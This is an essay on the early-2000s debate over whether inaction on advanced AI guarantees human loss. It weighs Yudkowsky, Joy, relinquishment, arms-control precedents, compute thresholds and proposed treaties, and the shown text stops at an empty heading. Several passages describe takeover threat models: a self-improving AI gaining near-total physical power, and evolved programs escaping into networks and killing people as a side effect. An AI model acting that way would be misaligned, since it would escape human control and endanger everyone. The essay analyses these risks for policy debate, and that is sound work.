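# Does doing nothing about advanced AI guarantee a human loss? The argument for urgent action in the early 2000s

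## The argument and the setting in which it was made

Around the year 2000, a small number of writers argued that humanity would lose if it did nothing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They expected machines more intelligent than people within a few decades, together with other inventions capable of wiping out the human race, and concluded that doing nothing could not keep anyone safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI then about twenty years old, described the problem in terms of a game. "It's not enough to go one more day without losing," he wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). He argued that somebody had to try to win, which meant bringing about the Singularity, the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence.

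Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shared the alarm but wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous research. Sceptics replied that no danger comparable to AI's was close enough to justify hurrying. Yudkowsky's plan set 2010 as the target date for a self-improving AI, but the dispute has continued past it. In January 2026 several of the same people met online to argue the matter again, this time with Yudkowsky on the opposite side.

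### From the Extropians list to *Wired*

Much of the early argument took place by email. The Extropians were a loose circle of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the biological limits on human life and intelligence. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), written by a transhumanist, lists Yudkowsky, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More among the most influential voices on the Extropians mailing list in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

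A second list, SL4, took its name from the top of a scale of "future shock levels", which Yudkowsky used to rank people by the most advanced technology they could contemplate comfortably. Its members could therefore take for granted much that outsiders would have disputed. In January 2002, Dan Clemmensen lamented on SL4 that he had lost his 1996 paper *Paths to the Singularity*, and another member who had kept a copy posted it back to him. The paper contains one of the earliest versions of the argument against delay.

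Yudkowsky's plan called for a non-profit organisation to carry it out. He guessed that about $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would keep it going for three years. The organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was founded in July 2000. Yudkowsky had imagined an open-source AI industry spread across the world, but soon after the founding he added a note calling much of the plan obsolete, because he now thought a small private team might manage the job. In June 2001 the Institute published his near-book-length design study, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001).

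By then the subject had reached a much larger public. In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* printed Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a long essay on robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Joy saw a common danger in their products' ability to copy themselves, since one machine or organism could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also feared that individuals and small groups would be able to use these technologies with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large plants. Joy's warning carried weight because he had helped to build the industry he was warning about and had co-chaired the US President's advisory committee on information technology. Karin (2000), the director of a supercomputing partnership, reported in July that the article was "getting a lot of buzz" and that Joy had aired the same worries at Aspen Institute forums and on CNN. Even Kilty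 (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, a critique by a disappointed reader, began by noting that the magazine *Brill's Content* had put Joy on its Influence List for the year.

### The technologies

These writers seldom discussed AI alone. Three technologies came up together, and the argument depends on how each was supposed to affect the others.

They mostly had in mind a *seed AI*, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then uses the intelligence it gains to redesign itself again, until it passes human ability. The end point would be a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Yudkowsky thought the last stretch would most likely go extremely fast, and advised designers to plan for it to take weeks or even hours. If it did, the first such machine would, at least potentially, have almost complete physical power over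 the world, and its makers would get no second attempt.

Yudkowsky therefore proposed *Friendly AI*, meaning AI that acts to benefit people and not to harm them. The term covered any system advanced enough to make plans in the real world. A Friendly AI would be able to rewrite its own goals but would have no reason to, much as Gandhi was free to become cruel but had no wish to because he cared about people. Yudkowsky did not mean rules imposed on an unwilling machine, like the robot laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The nearest term today is *aligned AI*.

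Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed building of objects atom by atom. Its central device is the assembler, which Clemmensen described as a tiny machine that can build other tiny machines, including more assemblers. If each assembler copies itself once per round, one becomes more than a billion after thirty rounds. This seemed to make two disasters possible. "Grey goo" was the accidental release of machines that copy themselves without limit and consume the living world; "nanowar" was the deliberate military use of the technology. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) judged the accident the smaller worry because engineers could, for instance, make the machines dependent on a chemical that does not occur in nature, a precaution that would not stop someone who wanted to cause the destruction.

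An upload is a human mind copied into a computer by emulating the brain. Some on the lists saw this as a gentler path to superintelligence, because the superior minds would once have been people. Eugene Leitl, a regular opponent of Yudkowsky's on the Extropians list, thought it would come too late to help. *Re: Keeping AI at bay* (Leitl, 2001) explains that an emulation must record a brain's anatomy and then compute the behaviour of its neurons in fine detail, which makes it slow and power-intensive. A program bred to suit the hardware would run many orders of magnitude more efficiently. AI would therefore probably arrive first, and people might die as a side effect of its growth.

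Any one of these technologies might lead to the others. A superintelligence could design assemblers, and assemblers could supply the computing power for a superintelligence. The order in which they arrived therefore mattered, and Yudkowsky wanted AI to come before nanotechnology.

### The argument in four premises

No single text of the period sets the reasoning out in full. Assembled from several of them, it runs as follows.

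1. Somebody will develop the technology whatever we do.
2. If it arrives without precautions, humanity loses.
3. Waiting exposes us to other catastrophes.
4. Some available action improves the odds.

Therefore inaction is a losing choice.

Without the first premise, everyone could avoid the danger by leaving the technology alone, and without the second there would be little danger to avoid. These two premises alone give no reason to hurry, because they are compatible with fifty years of careful preparation, provided that the builders can also be persuaded to take that long. The third premise makes the matter urgent, because if something else may destroy civilisation in the meantime, each year of preparation is another year in which that could happen. The argument also needs the fourth premise, because a person who can do nothing to improve the odds loses nothing by not acting.

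The word "we" obscures a further assumption, which is that a given person's contribution would make a difference. If it would not, the argument gives that person no reason to act. For example, if another group is already taking adequate precautions, a particular laboratory or government may do nothing without harming anyone, even if all four premises are true.

The second premise also changed meaning in these years. In the 1999 plan, the loss came chiefly from nanotechnological weapons, and AI was the way to avoid it. At the time, Yudkowsky worried less about a malevolent machine than about nervous directors who would insist at the last minute on unworkable Asimov-style laws. By June 2001 he was treating most forms of unfriendly AI as a threat to human survival. In a post to SL4, Yudkowsky (2004) described his earlier belief in "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences as a mistake.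 The argument had changed from a case for building AI quickly to a case for quickly building a particular kind of AI before somebody built the other kind, and only in this revised version did precautions in AI design matter.

Clemmensen had offered a shorter argument for urgency that doesn't rely on probabilities. He believed that a superhuman entity was bound to appear and would turn out either good or bad, and he argued that sooner was better in both cases. Delay would be futile if the entity were bad, and if it were good, delay would deny its benefits to everyone who died in the meantime.

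Both branches of the argument are open to objection. Delaying a bad outcome by twenty years would give billions of people twenty more years of life, which matters even if the outcome stays the same. And the conclusion follows only if the delay cannot be used to turn a bad outcome into a good one. Clemmensen saw this second difficulty and answered that another group would build the entity first while the careful one was "dithering", or that the entity would turn out the same whatever its makers did. The entire case for Friendly AI depends on rejecting the latter claim.

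### Three ways of doing nothing

"Doing nothing" can describe three quite different kinds of conduct.

Doing nothing can mean not building advanced AI. For example, a research group in 2000 might have had a promising design for a seed AI but decided not to build it because it judged the risk too great. Someone who condemned this as inaction would be recommending that the group build the AI.

Doing nothing can mean *not preparing for AI that others build*. For example, a university department might follow a rival's work on a self-improving program but never study how to give such a program safe goals. The department could remedy this by researching safety and trying to get the rival to use the results, and would not need to build an AI itself.

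Doing nothing can also mean not restricting anyone from building advanced AI. For example, a government might know that several companies are trying to build a seed AI, but pass no law, sign no treaty and inspect no laboratory. The remedy in this case is to stop or slow the builders.

The group that leaves its design unbuilt is doing what a restrictor would ask, though a builder would call it a failure to act. A premise such as "inaction is fatal" therefore doesn't support any particular course until its author specifies what counts as inaction. Joy was as impatient with passivity as Yudkowsky, but he used that urgency to argue for restriction. He wrote that "Knowing is not a rationale for not acting" and that further delay seemed unacceptable. He wanted *relinquishment*, an agreement to stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous.

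Leitl wanted developers to "hold the horses until we're ready". When another member asked what being ready would mean, he replied that people should first reduce their vulnerability. Yudkowsky (2001), who thought slowing down would raise the risk, answered Leitl on the Extropians list. He demanded an explanation of how it would lower the risk, at least as detailed as his own argument that it would raise it.

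| Position | Build advanced AI? | Prepare for AI that others build? | Restrict everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemmensen, 1996 | Yes, as early as possible | No; the effort is futile | No |
| Joy, 2000 | No | Doubtful; defensive shields would be as dangerous as the threat | Yes, with verification |
| Leitl, 2001 | Not yet | Yes, by making people less vulnerable | Wanted a delay, without saying who would enforce it |
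| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Yes, if Friendly | Yes, by winning other projects over to Friendly AI | No |
| Yudkowsky in 2026, according to Mindplex | No | Nearly hopeless with present methods | Yes, by a treaty backed by force |

None of these positions involves action in every column, so anyone who holds one can be accused of doing nothing in at least one respect. Yudkowsky's two rows are nearly opposite. In 2001 he opposed both regulation and relinquishment and wanted his own institute to build the machine. By 2026 he wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would stand ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He still thought inaction was unsafe, but he feared a different kind of inaction.

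### What counts as losing

"Loss" is no clearer than "inaction". The most useful definition from the period is Bostrom's. He defined an *existential risk* as one that threatens either to wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Extinction is the plainer kind of human loss. Bostrom called sudden extinction a "bang", and among its likely causes he ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan used a stricter standard, defining failure as any event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system. A war that killed billions but left survivors would "probably count as at least a partial failure", though the survivors or their descendants could still reach the Singularity. The plan therefore included survival stations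 in space and an archive of AI research that might outlast a nuclear war.

A permanently curtailed future is harder to recognise, because people may go on living in it. Bostrom distinguished three forms. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity never reaches what he called posthumanity. In a "shriek", humanity reaches it, but only in a very narrow form compared with what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly loses nearly everything that people value.

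If superintelligence is the only route to most of what humanity could become, a successful and permanent ban on AI is an existential disaster under the definition of a crunch, even if everyone lives comfortably. On that reading, inaction guarantees a loss almost by definition. But a thirty-year pause is not permanent, and not everyone accepts the values behind this definition. Joy considered the prospect of people transferring their minds into machines and thought that "on this path our humanity may well be lost". He would have counted as a loss some of what a transhumanist would count as unrealised potential.

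The ordinary death of people now alive is a third meaning, and it falls outside Bostrom's definition. If everyone living today dies of old age and their grandchildren flourish, no existential catastrophe has occurred. Yet these deaths gave the case for haste much of its emotional force. In the good branch of Clemmensen's argument, the only harms from delay are these deaths and the loss of species and ecosystems in the same years. Max More made the point again at the January 2026 reunion, where, according to Mindplex, he stressed the risk of *not* using advanced AI, which might prevent the "extinction" of every living person by ageing.

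More's use of the word combines two losses that support different choices. If the aim is to save people now alive, a delay of fifty years is a catastrophe for most of them, and a fairly dangerous AI might be worth the risk. But fifty years matters very little to the whole future of the species compared with a small reduction in the chance of extinction, unless some other catastrophe is likely to strike first. A writer who switches between these aims can make waiting look fatal under the first and reckless building look acceptable under the second.

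### A certain loss and a likelier one

Suppose that astronomers find an asteroid several kilometres across on course to hit the Earth. Bostrom thought that, given enough warning, people would have a good chance of diverting such an asteroid with a nuclear-armed rocket. If nobody launches one, everybody might die. If we assume that everybody would, then inaction guarantees the loss, and almost any response is worth trying, even a rocket with a one in twenty chance of working, because the result cannot be worse than that of doing nothing.

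A slow illness is different. Suppose a disease kills three in ten patients over the next decade, and an operation cures it but kills one in ten. The operation is the better bet. If it kills four in ten, it is the worse bet, although the disease is no milder. And if surgeons expect a safer technique in two years, waiting may be best. Inaction is a gamble here, and nobody can judge it without knowing how dangerous the treatment is.

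Whether inaction guarantees a loss determines how much the argument has to prove. If it does, an advocate of action need only show that the action has some chance of success. If it does not, the advocate must show that loss is less likely after acting than after waiting. This requires an honest estimate of the harm that the action might do, because building an AI could itself cause the loss.

Some of the early texts read like the asteroid case. Yudkowsky wrote that his projection of the future without intervention "ends with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons". A few paragraphs later he was more cautious. He admitted that he had difficulty picturing the descent into chaos in detail. He thought most of the Earth's population would likely be casualties, but called the end of humanity itself only "a significant probability". The estimates that Joy collected were alarming,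 but they also left humanity a good chance of survival. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of coming through.

Yudkowsky's own method of choosing did not require a guaranteed loss. He held that we should compare how far each action shifts the probabilities of the possible futures. In the exchange with Leitl, he compared accepting a 20 per cent risk for certain with following a policy that would almost always lead to a 60 per cent risk. He invented these figures, but the comparison has the same form as the one about the illness. This version of the argument is easier to defend but also more demanding, because it depends entirely on whether the probabilities are roughly right.

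"Sooner or later the odds run out," Yudkowsky wrote, and this is correct if the yearly chance of catastrophe never falls. At a steady 1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five hundred. But catastrophe is a near-certainty only if inaction continues for ever. The argument does not show that a ten-year delay is fatal, and it no longer holds if people find another way to lower the yearly chance.

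The asteroid also differs from AI in that it keeps coming whatever people decide, while an AI arrives only if people build it. If every group able to build one held back, there would be no disaster to prevent, so the comparison depends on the claim that some of them will go ahead regardless.

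## Whether the technology would come anyway

Joy challenged the claim that the technology would come anyway by proposing relinquishment. The replies to his proposal in 2000 and 2001 contain most of the arguments that people still use against a ban on advanced AI.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy settled on relinquishment, which he acknowledged meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", after ruling out two alternatives. The first was to spread into space before disaster struck, but this would leave most people behind, and the emigrants might take the danger with them. The second was to build a defence against each technology. Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s, suggested protecting the living world with an artificial immune system of tiny machines. In *Wired* (2000), Joy objected that such a system could attack the living world itself, much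 as the body's immune system sometimes attacks healthy tissue.

Joy knew how hard it is to stop a project that has gathered momentum. Fear of a German atomic bomb had started the Manhattan Project, yet its physicists carried on after Germany surrendered, when their first test was nearly ready. Joy blamed people for this, quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought the Americans dropped the bomb because nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no. The Baruch Plan of June 1946, which grew out of a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency, was an early chance to prevent the arms race, but the United Nations never adopted it, and the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949.

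Joy took hope from the example of biological weapons. The United States gave up developing them without waiting for other countries to do the same, and treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy explained the decision by saying that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them does the hard work for its enemies. He thought the same was true of self-replicating machines and organisms.

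Joy worried more about verification. He argued that the harder it is to distinguish forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to check that people have stopped. Nuclear tests leave measurable radioactivity, and governments could keep weapons research in a few national laboratories. But companies would pursue genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit, and some of the forbidden work would consist only of information on computers. Joy therefore expected inspections on an unprecedented scale, and he thought many people would resist the loss of privacy and commercial secrecy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it.

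### The replies of Kurzweil, More and Yudkowsky

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers and had often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it followed from the shrinking of components throughout industry and many groups were working on it for different reasons. He also argued that any country that abandoned such fields would ruin its economy, and that a broad ban would drive research underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

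He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. Under one proposed guideline, engineers would not build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Under another, a machine would not carry the instructions for copying itself and would have to request them from a secure central server. These proposals make sense only if rules can influence how people build a technology even when its arrival is certain, and they would not stop a developer who ignored them.

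Max More argued in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised medical benefits and military power. He noted that the world had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though they were terrifying and fairly easy to detect, and he put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero". Partial relinquishment, in his view, would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should develop the technology faster and learn to defend themselves.

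More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a believer gives up a little to avoid an infinite loss. He thought relinquishment was a bad wager because it would almost certainly fail and would sacrifice a great deal, including treatments for sick people. He added that he might reject it even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he valued the growth of knowledge and human ability above mere survival. Evidence about whether a ban is feasible could not settle that disagreement, which is about what counts as losing.

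Yudkowsky gave the most systematic version of the argument in *Creating Friendly AI*. He began by objecting that Joy often wrote that "we" must relinquish these technologies, as though humanity were united. If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could more easily end world hunger or make every nation a liberal democracy. At most, he argued, the United States and most other governments might adopt a policy against AI.

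He then distinguished *catalytic* technologies, such as AI and nanotechnology, from others such as cloning and genetically modified food. Opponents of cloning can tolerate a few violations, since they succeed if cloning stays too rare to affect society much, but opponents of a catalytic technology must prevent anyone from ever developing it.

Yudkowsky expected computing power to keep growing, bringing AI within reach of disobedient nations, then factions, then "a lone hacker in a basement", until intelligence might emerge by accident. He would not believe anyone who claimed they could halt this growth until they got the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

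Finally, he argued that a failed ban would do harm. It would drive AI projects out of public view and stop academics from sharing what they knew about making AI safe. The lead would pass to nations or factions less likely to take precautions. A ban would also slow AI research much more than it slowed the production of faster computers, so by the time somebody built an AI, more people would have the hardware to do it.

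The comparison with world hunger is the weakest part of the argument. Ending hunger requires many governments to sustain a difficult effort for decades, whereas a ban on AI requires restraint only from those able to build it. If few can build it, a ban might succeed even in an otherwise deeply divided world.

The number of potential builders matters so much because a single violation is enough to defeat the ban. Suppose, with invented figures, that each party able to build the AI has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the ban in any year, independently of the others. With five parties, the ban has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting ten years, but with fifty it has the same chance of lasting only one year. Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore depends heavily on his forecast that cheaper computing would keep increasing the number of parties able to build the AI.

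### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that somebody will eventually build it, that somebody will build it soon, or that no policy can change who builds it or when. People who argue against a ban often use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

The claim that somebody will eventually build advanced AI is easy to believe and almost impossible to refute. If the laws of physics allow a machine and people would profit from having it, somebody will probably make it, given enough time. But this claim on its own is not a reason to hurry.

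The claim that somebody will build advanced AI soon is a forecast about the pace of research, and it may be wrong. Kurzweil based his forecast on a long record of exponential growth in computing and other fields. Companies and governments were paying for that growth, so we can't infer from the record how fast research would proceed if they stopped funding it or made it illegal.

The claim that no policy can change who builds advanced AI or when is much stronger, and Yudkowsky did not hold it. He predicted that a ban would considerably slow AI relative to computing power and give less careful builders the lead. He opposed relinquishment because he thought both changes would be for the worse. He said it would be sensible if a delay of a few years were worth having a disobedient state or faction build AI first.

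That is a matter of costs and benefits, on which the history of earlier bans can shed some light.

### What earlier restraint achieved

Joy's favourite example, the American renunciation of biological weapons, did not stop the Soviet Union from expanding its own programme. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union had helped to draft the treaty and signed it, but in the same years it secretly began a huge expansion, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir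 Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

This is very close to what More and Yudkowsky feared, since a responsible country stopped and a less scrupulous one went ahead in secret, with no treaty inspectors to catch it. Even so, the United States did not obviously lose by stopping. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet stockpile gave Moscow no decisive advantage. If biological weapons had been catalytic in Yudkowsky's sense, one undetected programme would have made the treaty worthless.

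The molecular biologists of the 1970s had an easier task. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and as far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

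The pause delayed some research by less than a year, and nobody at Asilomar was trying to stop that research permanently. It worked in a small group of specialists who mostly knew one another and had little money at stake. It is good evidence that researchers can change how a technology develops, but weak evidence that they could hold back one that governments or large companies badly wanted.

The world has gone much longer without human cloning. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, and in 2001 Yudkowsky noted that some scientists were already promising to clone a person. He thought a public backlash might at most confine cloning to secretive, expensive projects in poor countries. Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. However, an American team made cloned human embryos for stem-cell research in 2013, and a Chinese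 team cloned monkeys in 2018 using the method that produced Dolly.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI governance at Oxford, thinks such cases show the power of moral norms. He points out that nobody monitors every laboratory for human cloning, and that it doesn't happen because most researchers don't want to do it. That is probably part of the explanation. But cloning a person is also dangerous for the child, offers no military advantage and has few paying customers, so the norm has never faced the kind of pressure that a norm against advanced AI would.

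A norm can also fail even if almost everyone follows it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, which most of his profession considered irresponsible. Other scientists condemned him, and a court sent him to prison for three years. Society can absorb one such violation, but if he had built a catalytic technology instead, the punishment would have come too late.

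More cited nuclear weapons as a failure of restraint. Restraint did fail to keep them from being built, but efforts to limit who has them have gone better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Treaties were not the only cause. Many countries relied on an ally's protection, and it also helped that a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and possible to track.

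In none of these examples did governments permanently prevent a technology that was both feasible and militarily decisive. But in each, a policy or shared norm affected who developed the technology or when. The strongest claim of inevitability is therefore false as a general rule. Critics can still argue that AI would be harder to control than plutonium because, as Joy himself wrote, ideas do not have to be mined or refined.

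### Data centres and better algorithms

For now, building advanced AI takes a great deal of computing power as well as ideas. Yudkowsky's forecast assumed that better chips would put AI within reach of ever smaller groups. Chips did improve, but developers found that training on more data with more computing power made their systems more capable, and they bought chips by the thousand. The leading systems of 2026 come from organisations with very large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and depend on a small number of chip makers. In this respect, AI now looks more like nuclear technology than Joy or his critics expected.

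Nvidia's H100, one of the leading AI chips of 2023 and 2024, can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second while training a model, or about 1.3 × 10²² a year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about eight thousand of these chips for a year, well beyond the means of a lone programmer.

A medium-sized company could obtain eight thousand chips, however. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world had computing power equal to about 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, about two thousand times as much, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of it. Inspectors would therefore have to watch more than those three companies.

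Better algorithms make their job harder by reducing the number of operations needed for a given result. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms, although he still thought computing power was perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

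His colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that a law covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations may miss some very capable ones, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. That would help for a while, but if algorithms keep improving, any fixed threshold will eventually be too high.

The speed of improvement is uncertain. A study of the years 2012 to 2023 found that the computing power needed in the main stage of training to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), estimated a yearly fall of roughly sixteenfold to sixtyfold. It covered models from 2023 to 2025, used only those that had reached each level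 with the least computing power so far, and included later stages of training.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for treaties that depend on monitoring chips. Such treaties assume that inspectors can find every collection of chips large enough to be dangerous. Another member replied that Anthropic had spoken only of *most* of its models, so its most powerful ones might have needed more. The reply weakens the immediate worry, but it does little about the long-term one, since today's largest training run will also become cheaper to repeat.

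### The treaty proposed in 2025

Yudkowsky now supports the kind of ban he once called impossible. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they proposed an international treaty. It would set a very low limit on unsupervised computing power, perhaps eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and anyone who owned more chips would have to keep them where international inspectors could monitor their use. Yudkowsky and Soares also wanted to outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods, and thought governments should be ready to destroy an illegal data centre by force.

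The limit is less strict than it looks beside a training run that needs eight thousand chips. Eight H100s running for a year can do about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of 10²⁶. If the computing power needed for a given result falls threefold a year, then in a little over six years eight chips will be enough to reproduce the result of a 10²⁶-operation run. If it falls sixteenfold a year, they will be enough in two and a half years, and if it falls sixtyfold, in less than two.

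These sums probably overstate the danger under a treaty, because the measured rates of progress come from a period in which thousands of researchers shared ideas and ran large experiments. The treaty's ban on research is meant to slow that progress, but it would be the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can use satellites and electricity bills to help find a data centre, but not a mathematician with a better training method. The treaty might hold for decades if most improvements require big experiments, but for only a few years if a handful of people can make them with pencil and paper.

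Two of Yudkowsky's reasons from 2001 have weakened by his own standards, which helps explain his apparent contradiction. Large data centres have given governments something physical to control, at least for now. His warning that a failed ban would put careless builders ahead also assumed that a careful builder had a good chance of success. He now believes that either kind of builder would produce a machine that kills everyone. If so, it hardly matters which of them is ahead, and even a few years of delay are worthwhile.

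A policy weaker than a ban might also change when the technology arrives. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would also move much of that computing power from making AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster, and would use it to negotiate something more durable, such as the international agreement that MIRI advocates.

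### Whether a rival state would go ahead

The most common objection to any such agreement is that China, or another rival of the United States, would keep developing AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds a version of this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. He also believes that AI would bring great benefits and can be built safely.

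Yet Amodei does not think the pace is beyond anyone's control. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and that democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make AI safer. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that regulation can change what companies do and wrote that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable". But he doubted that the industry should be left to regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning the race.

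Competition makes it hard for anyone to stop alone. A joint statement reproduced by Jack Clark and signed by the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. But a company or government that would keep going if its rivals did may be willing to stop if they stopped too.

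Whether a treaty could work therefore depends on what each side would prefer if it could trust the other. The United States and China might each most want neither of them to build superintelligence, but still rather build it than let the other build it alone. In that case they race only out of fear, and good inspections could end the race by removing the fear. But if each most wants to be the only one to build it, each has a reason to cheat, and inspections help only if they catch the cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

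Ord thinks an agreement between the United States and China is more plausible than most people assume. He argues that leaders now have to extrapolate to see why AI might be dangerous, but if progress is gradual, they will later be able to see the danger in the systems around them and will want to protect their own families and countries. He also thinks it would be a poor strategy for either country to race for superintelligence to dominate the other. China would have a strong incentive to attack first if it saw that the United States was about to acquire technology that could neutralise its nuclear weapons.

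Ord complains that many people dismiss verification after less than a day's thought. He suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections, and the destruction of equal numbers of chips on both sides. During the Cold War, the Americans and the Soviets proved they had given up some of their bombers by sawing them in half and leaving the pieces where the other side could see them from above. The precedent is encouraging, but chips are much easier to hide than bombers, and AI methods can be copied from published papers.

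Ord's hopes also depend on gradual progress. If AI became dangerous suddenly, leaders might have no convincing warning until it was too late to negotiate. He admits that a moratorium might also backfire, because chips could pile up while many groups wait just below the forbidden level, ready to race as soon as it ends. To address this, he would extend the restrictions to the few companies that make crucial chip-making equipment.

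Both sides can cite American policy in the autumn of 2026. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But in October President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

It is also easy to misjudge what a rival is doing. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get there first, but the German project never came close. Western governments made the opposite mistake with the Soviet biological weapons programme, which they greatly underestimated for years. A government may start a race that nobody wanted if it assumes its rival will go ahead, but it may be deceived if it assumes restraint.

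Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Yudkowsky about a ban comes from their different views of what would happen to the first country to build superintelligence. If that country could control it, the prize would be enormous, and the temptation to cheat on a ban would be hard to remove. But no government would want to build it first if it understood that the machine would destroy its makers along with everyone else.

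## Whether AI built without precautions would mean a loss

Even the worried writers of 2001 usually said only that a carelessly built AI might kill everyone. Inaction guarantees a loss only if such an AI would kill everyone, a conclusion Yudkowsky took years to reach.

### How people might die as a side effect

Eugene Leitl, who wanted developers to wait until people were less vulnerable, gave one of the more concrete accounts of how the disaster might happen. In May 2001 he pointed out that hardware was improving much faster than programmers' ability to use it. He expected the gap to grow as molecular electronics arrived and fast optical networks linked the world's computers. There would be an enormous amount of computing power, most of it wasted on "buggy, bloated" code.

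He thought somebody would eventually find a way to breed programs by a kind of artificial evolution, keeping those that made the best use of the hardware. If one got into the network, by accident or on purpose, people would soon lose control. Soon after that they "might be dead, as a simple side effect of the new ecology's metabolism", even if the programs were not hostile to anyone.

The idle capacity matters because it would make the change abrupt. Suppose, for illustration, that the new program used existing chips a thousand times more efficiently. If chips double in power every eighteen months, better hardware would take fifteen years to provide the same gain. The program would provide it immediately, on computers people already had.

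Anders Sandberg replied on the list the same day. He said Leitl was assuming a sudden jump in software quality, and asked whether there was any reason to expect one. He argued that companies bought more hardware because it was cheaper than improving slow programs. If chip progress stalled for a while, they would have a strong incentive to improve the programs instead, and the gap would shrink gradually.

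So far Sandberg's picture has held up better. AI companies buy chips by the thousand because their programs can use them, and AI has become more capable through a long series of releases. Better algorithms make existing chips more useful, but even the estimated sixtyfold gain in a year is slower than Leitl's catastrophe.

Leitl's account also doesn't explain why a program that could spread through a network by using idle chips would go on to consume what people need to stay alive.

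### From a danger to the default outcome

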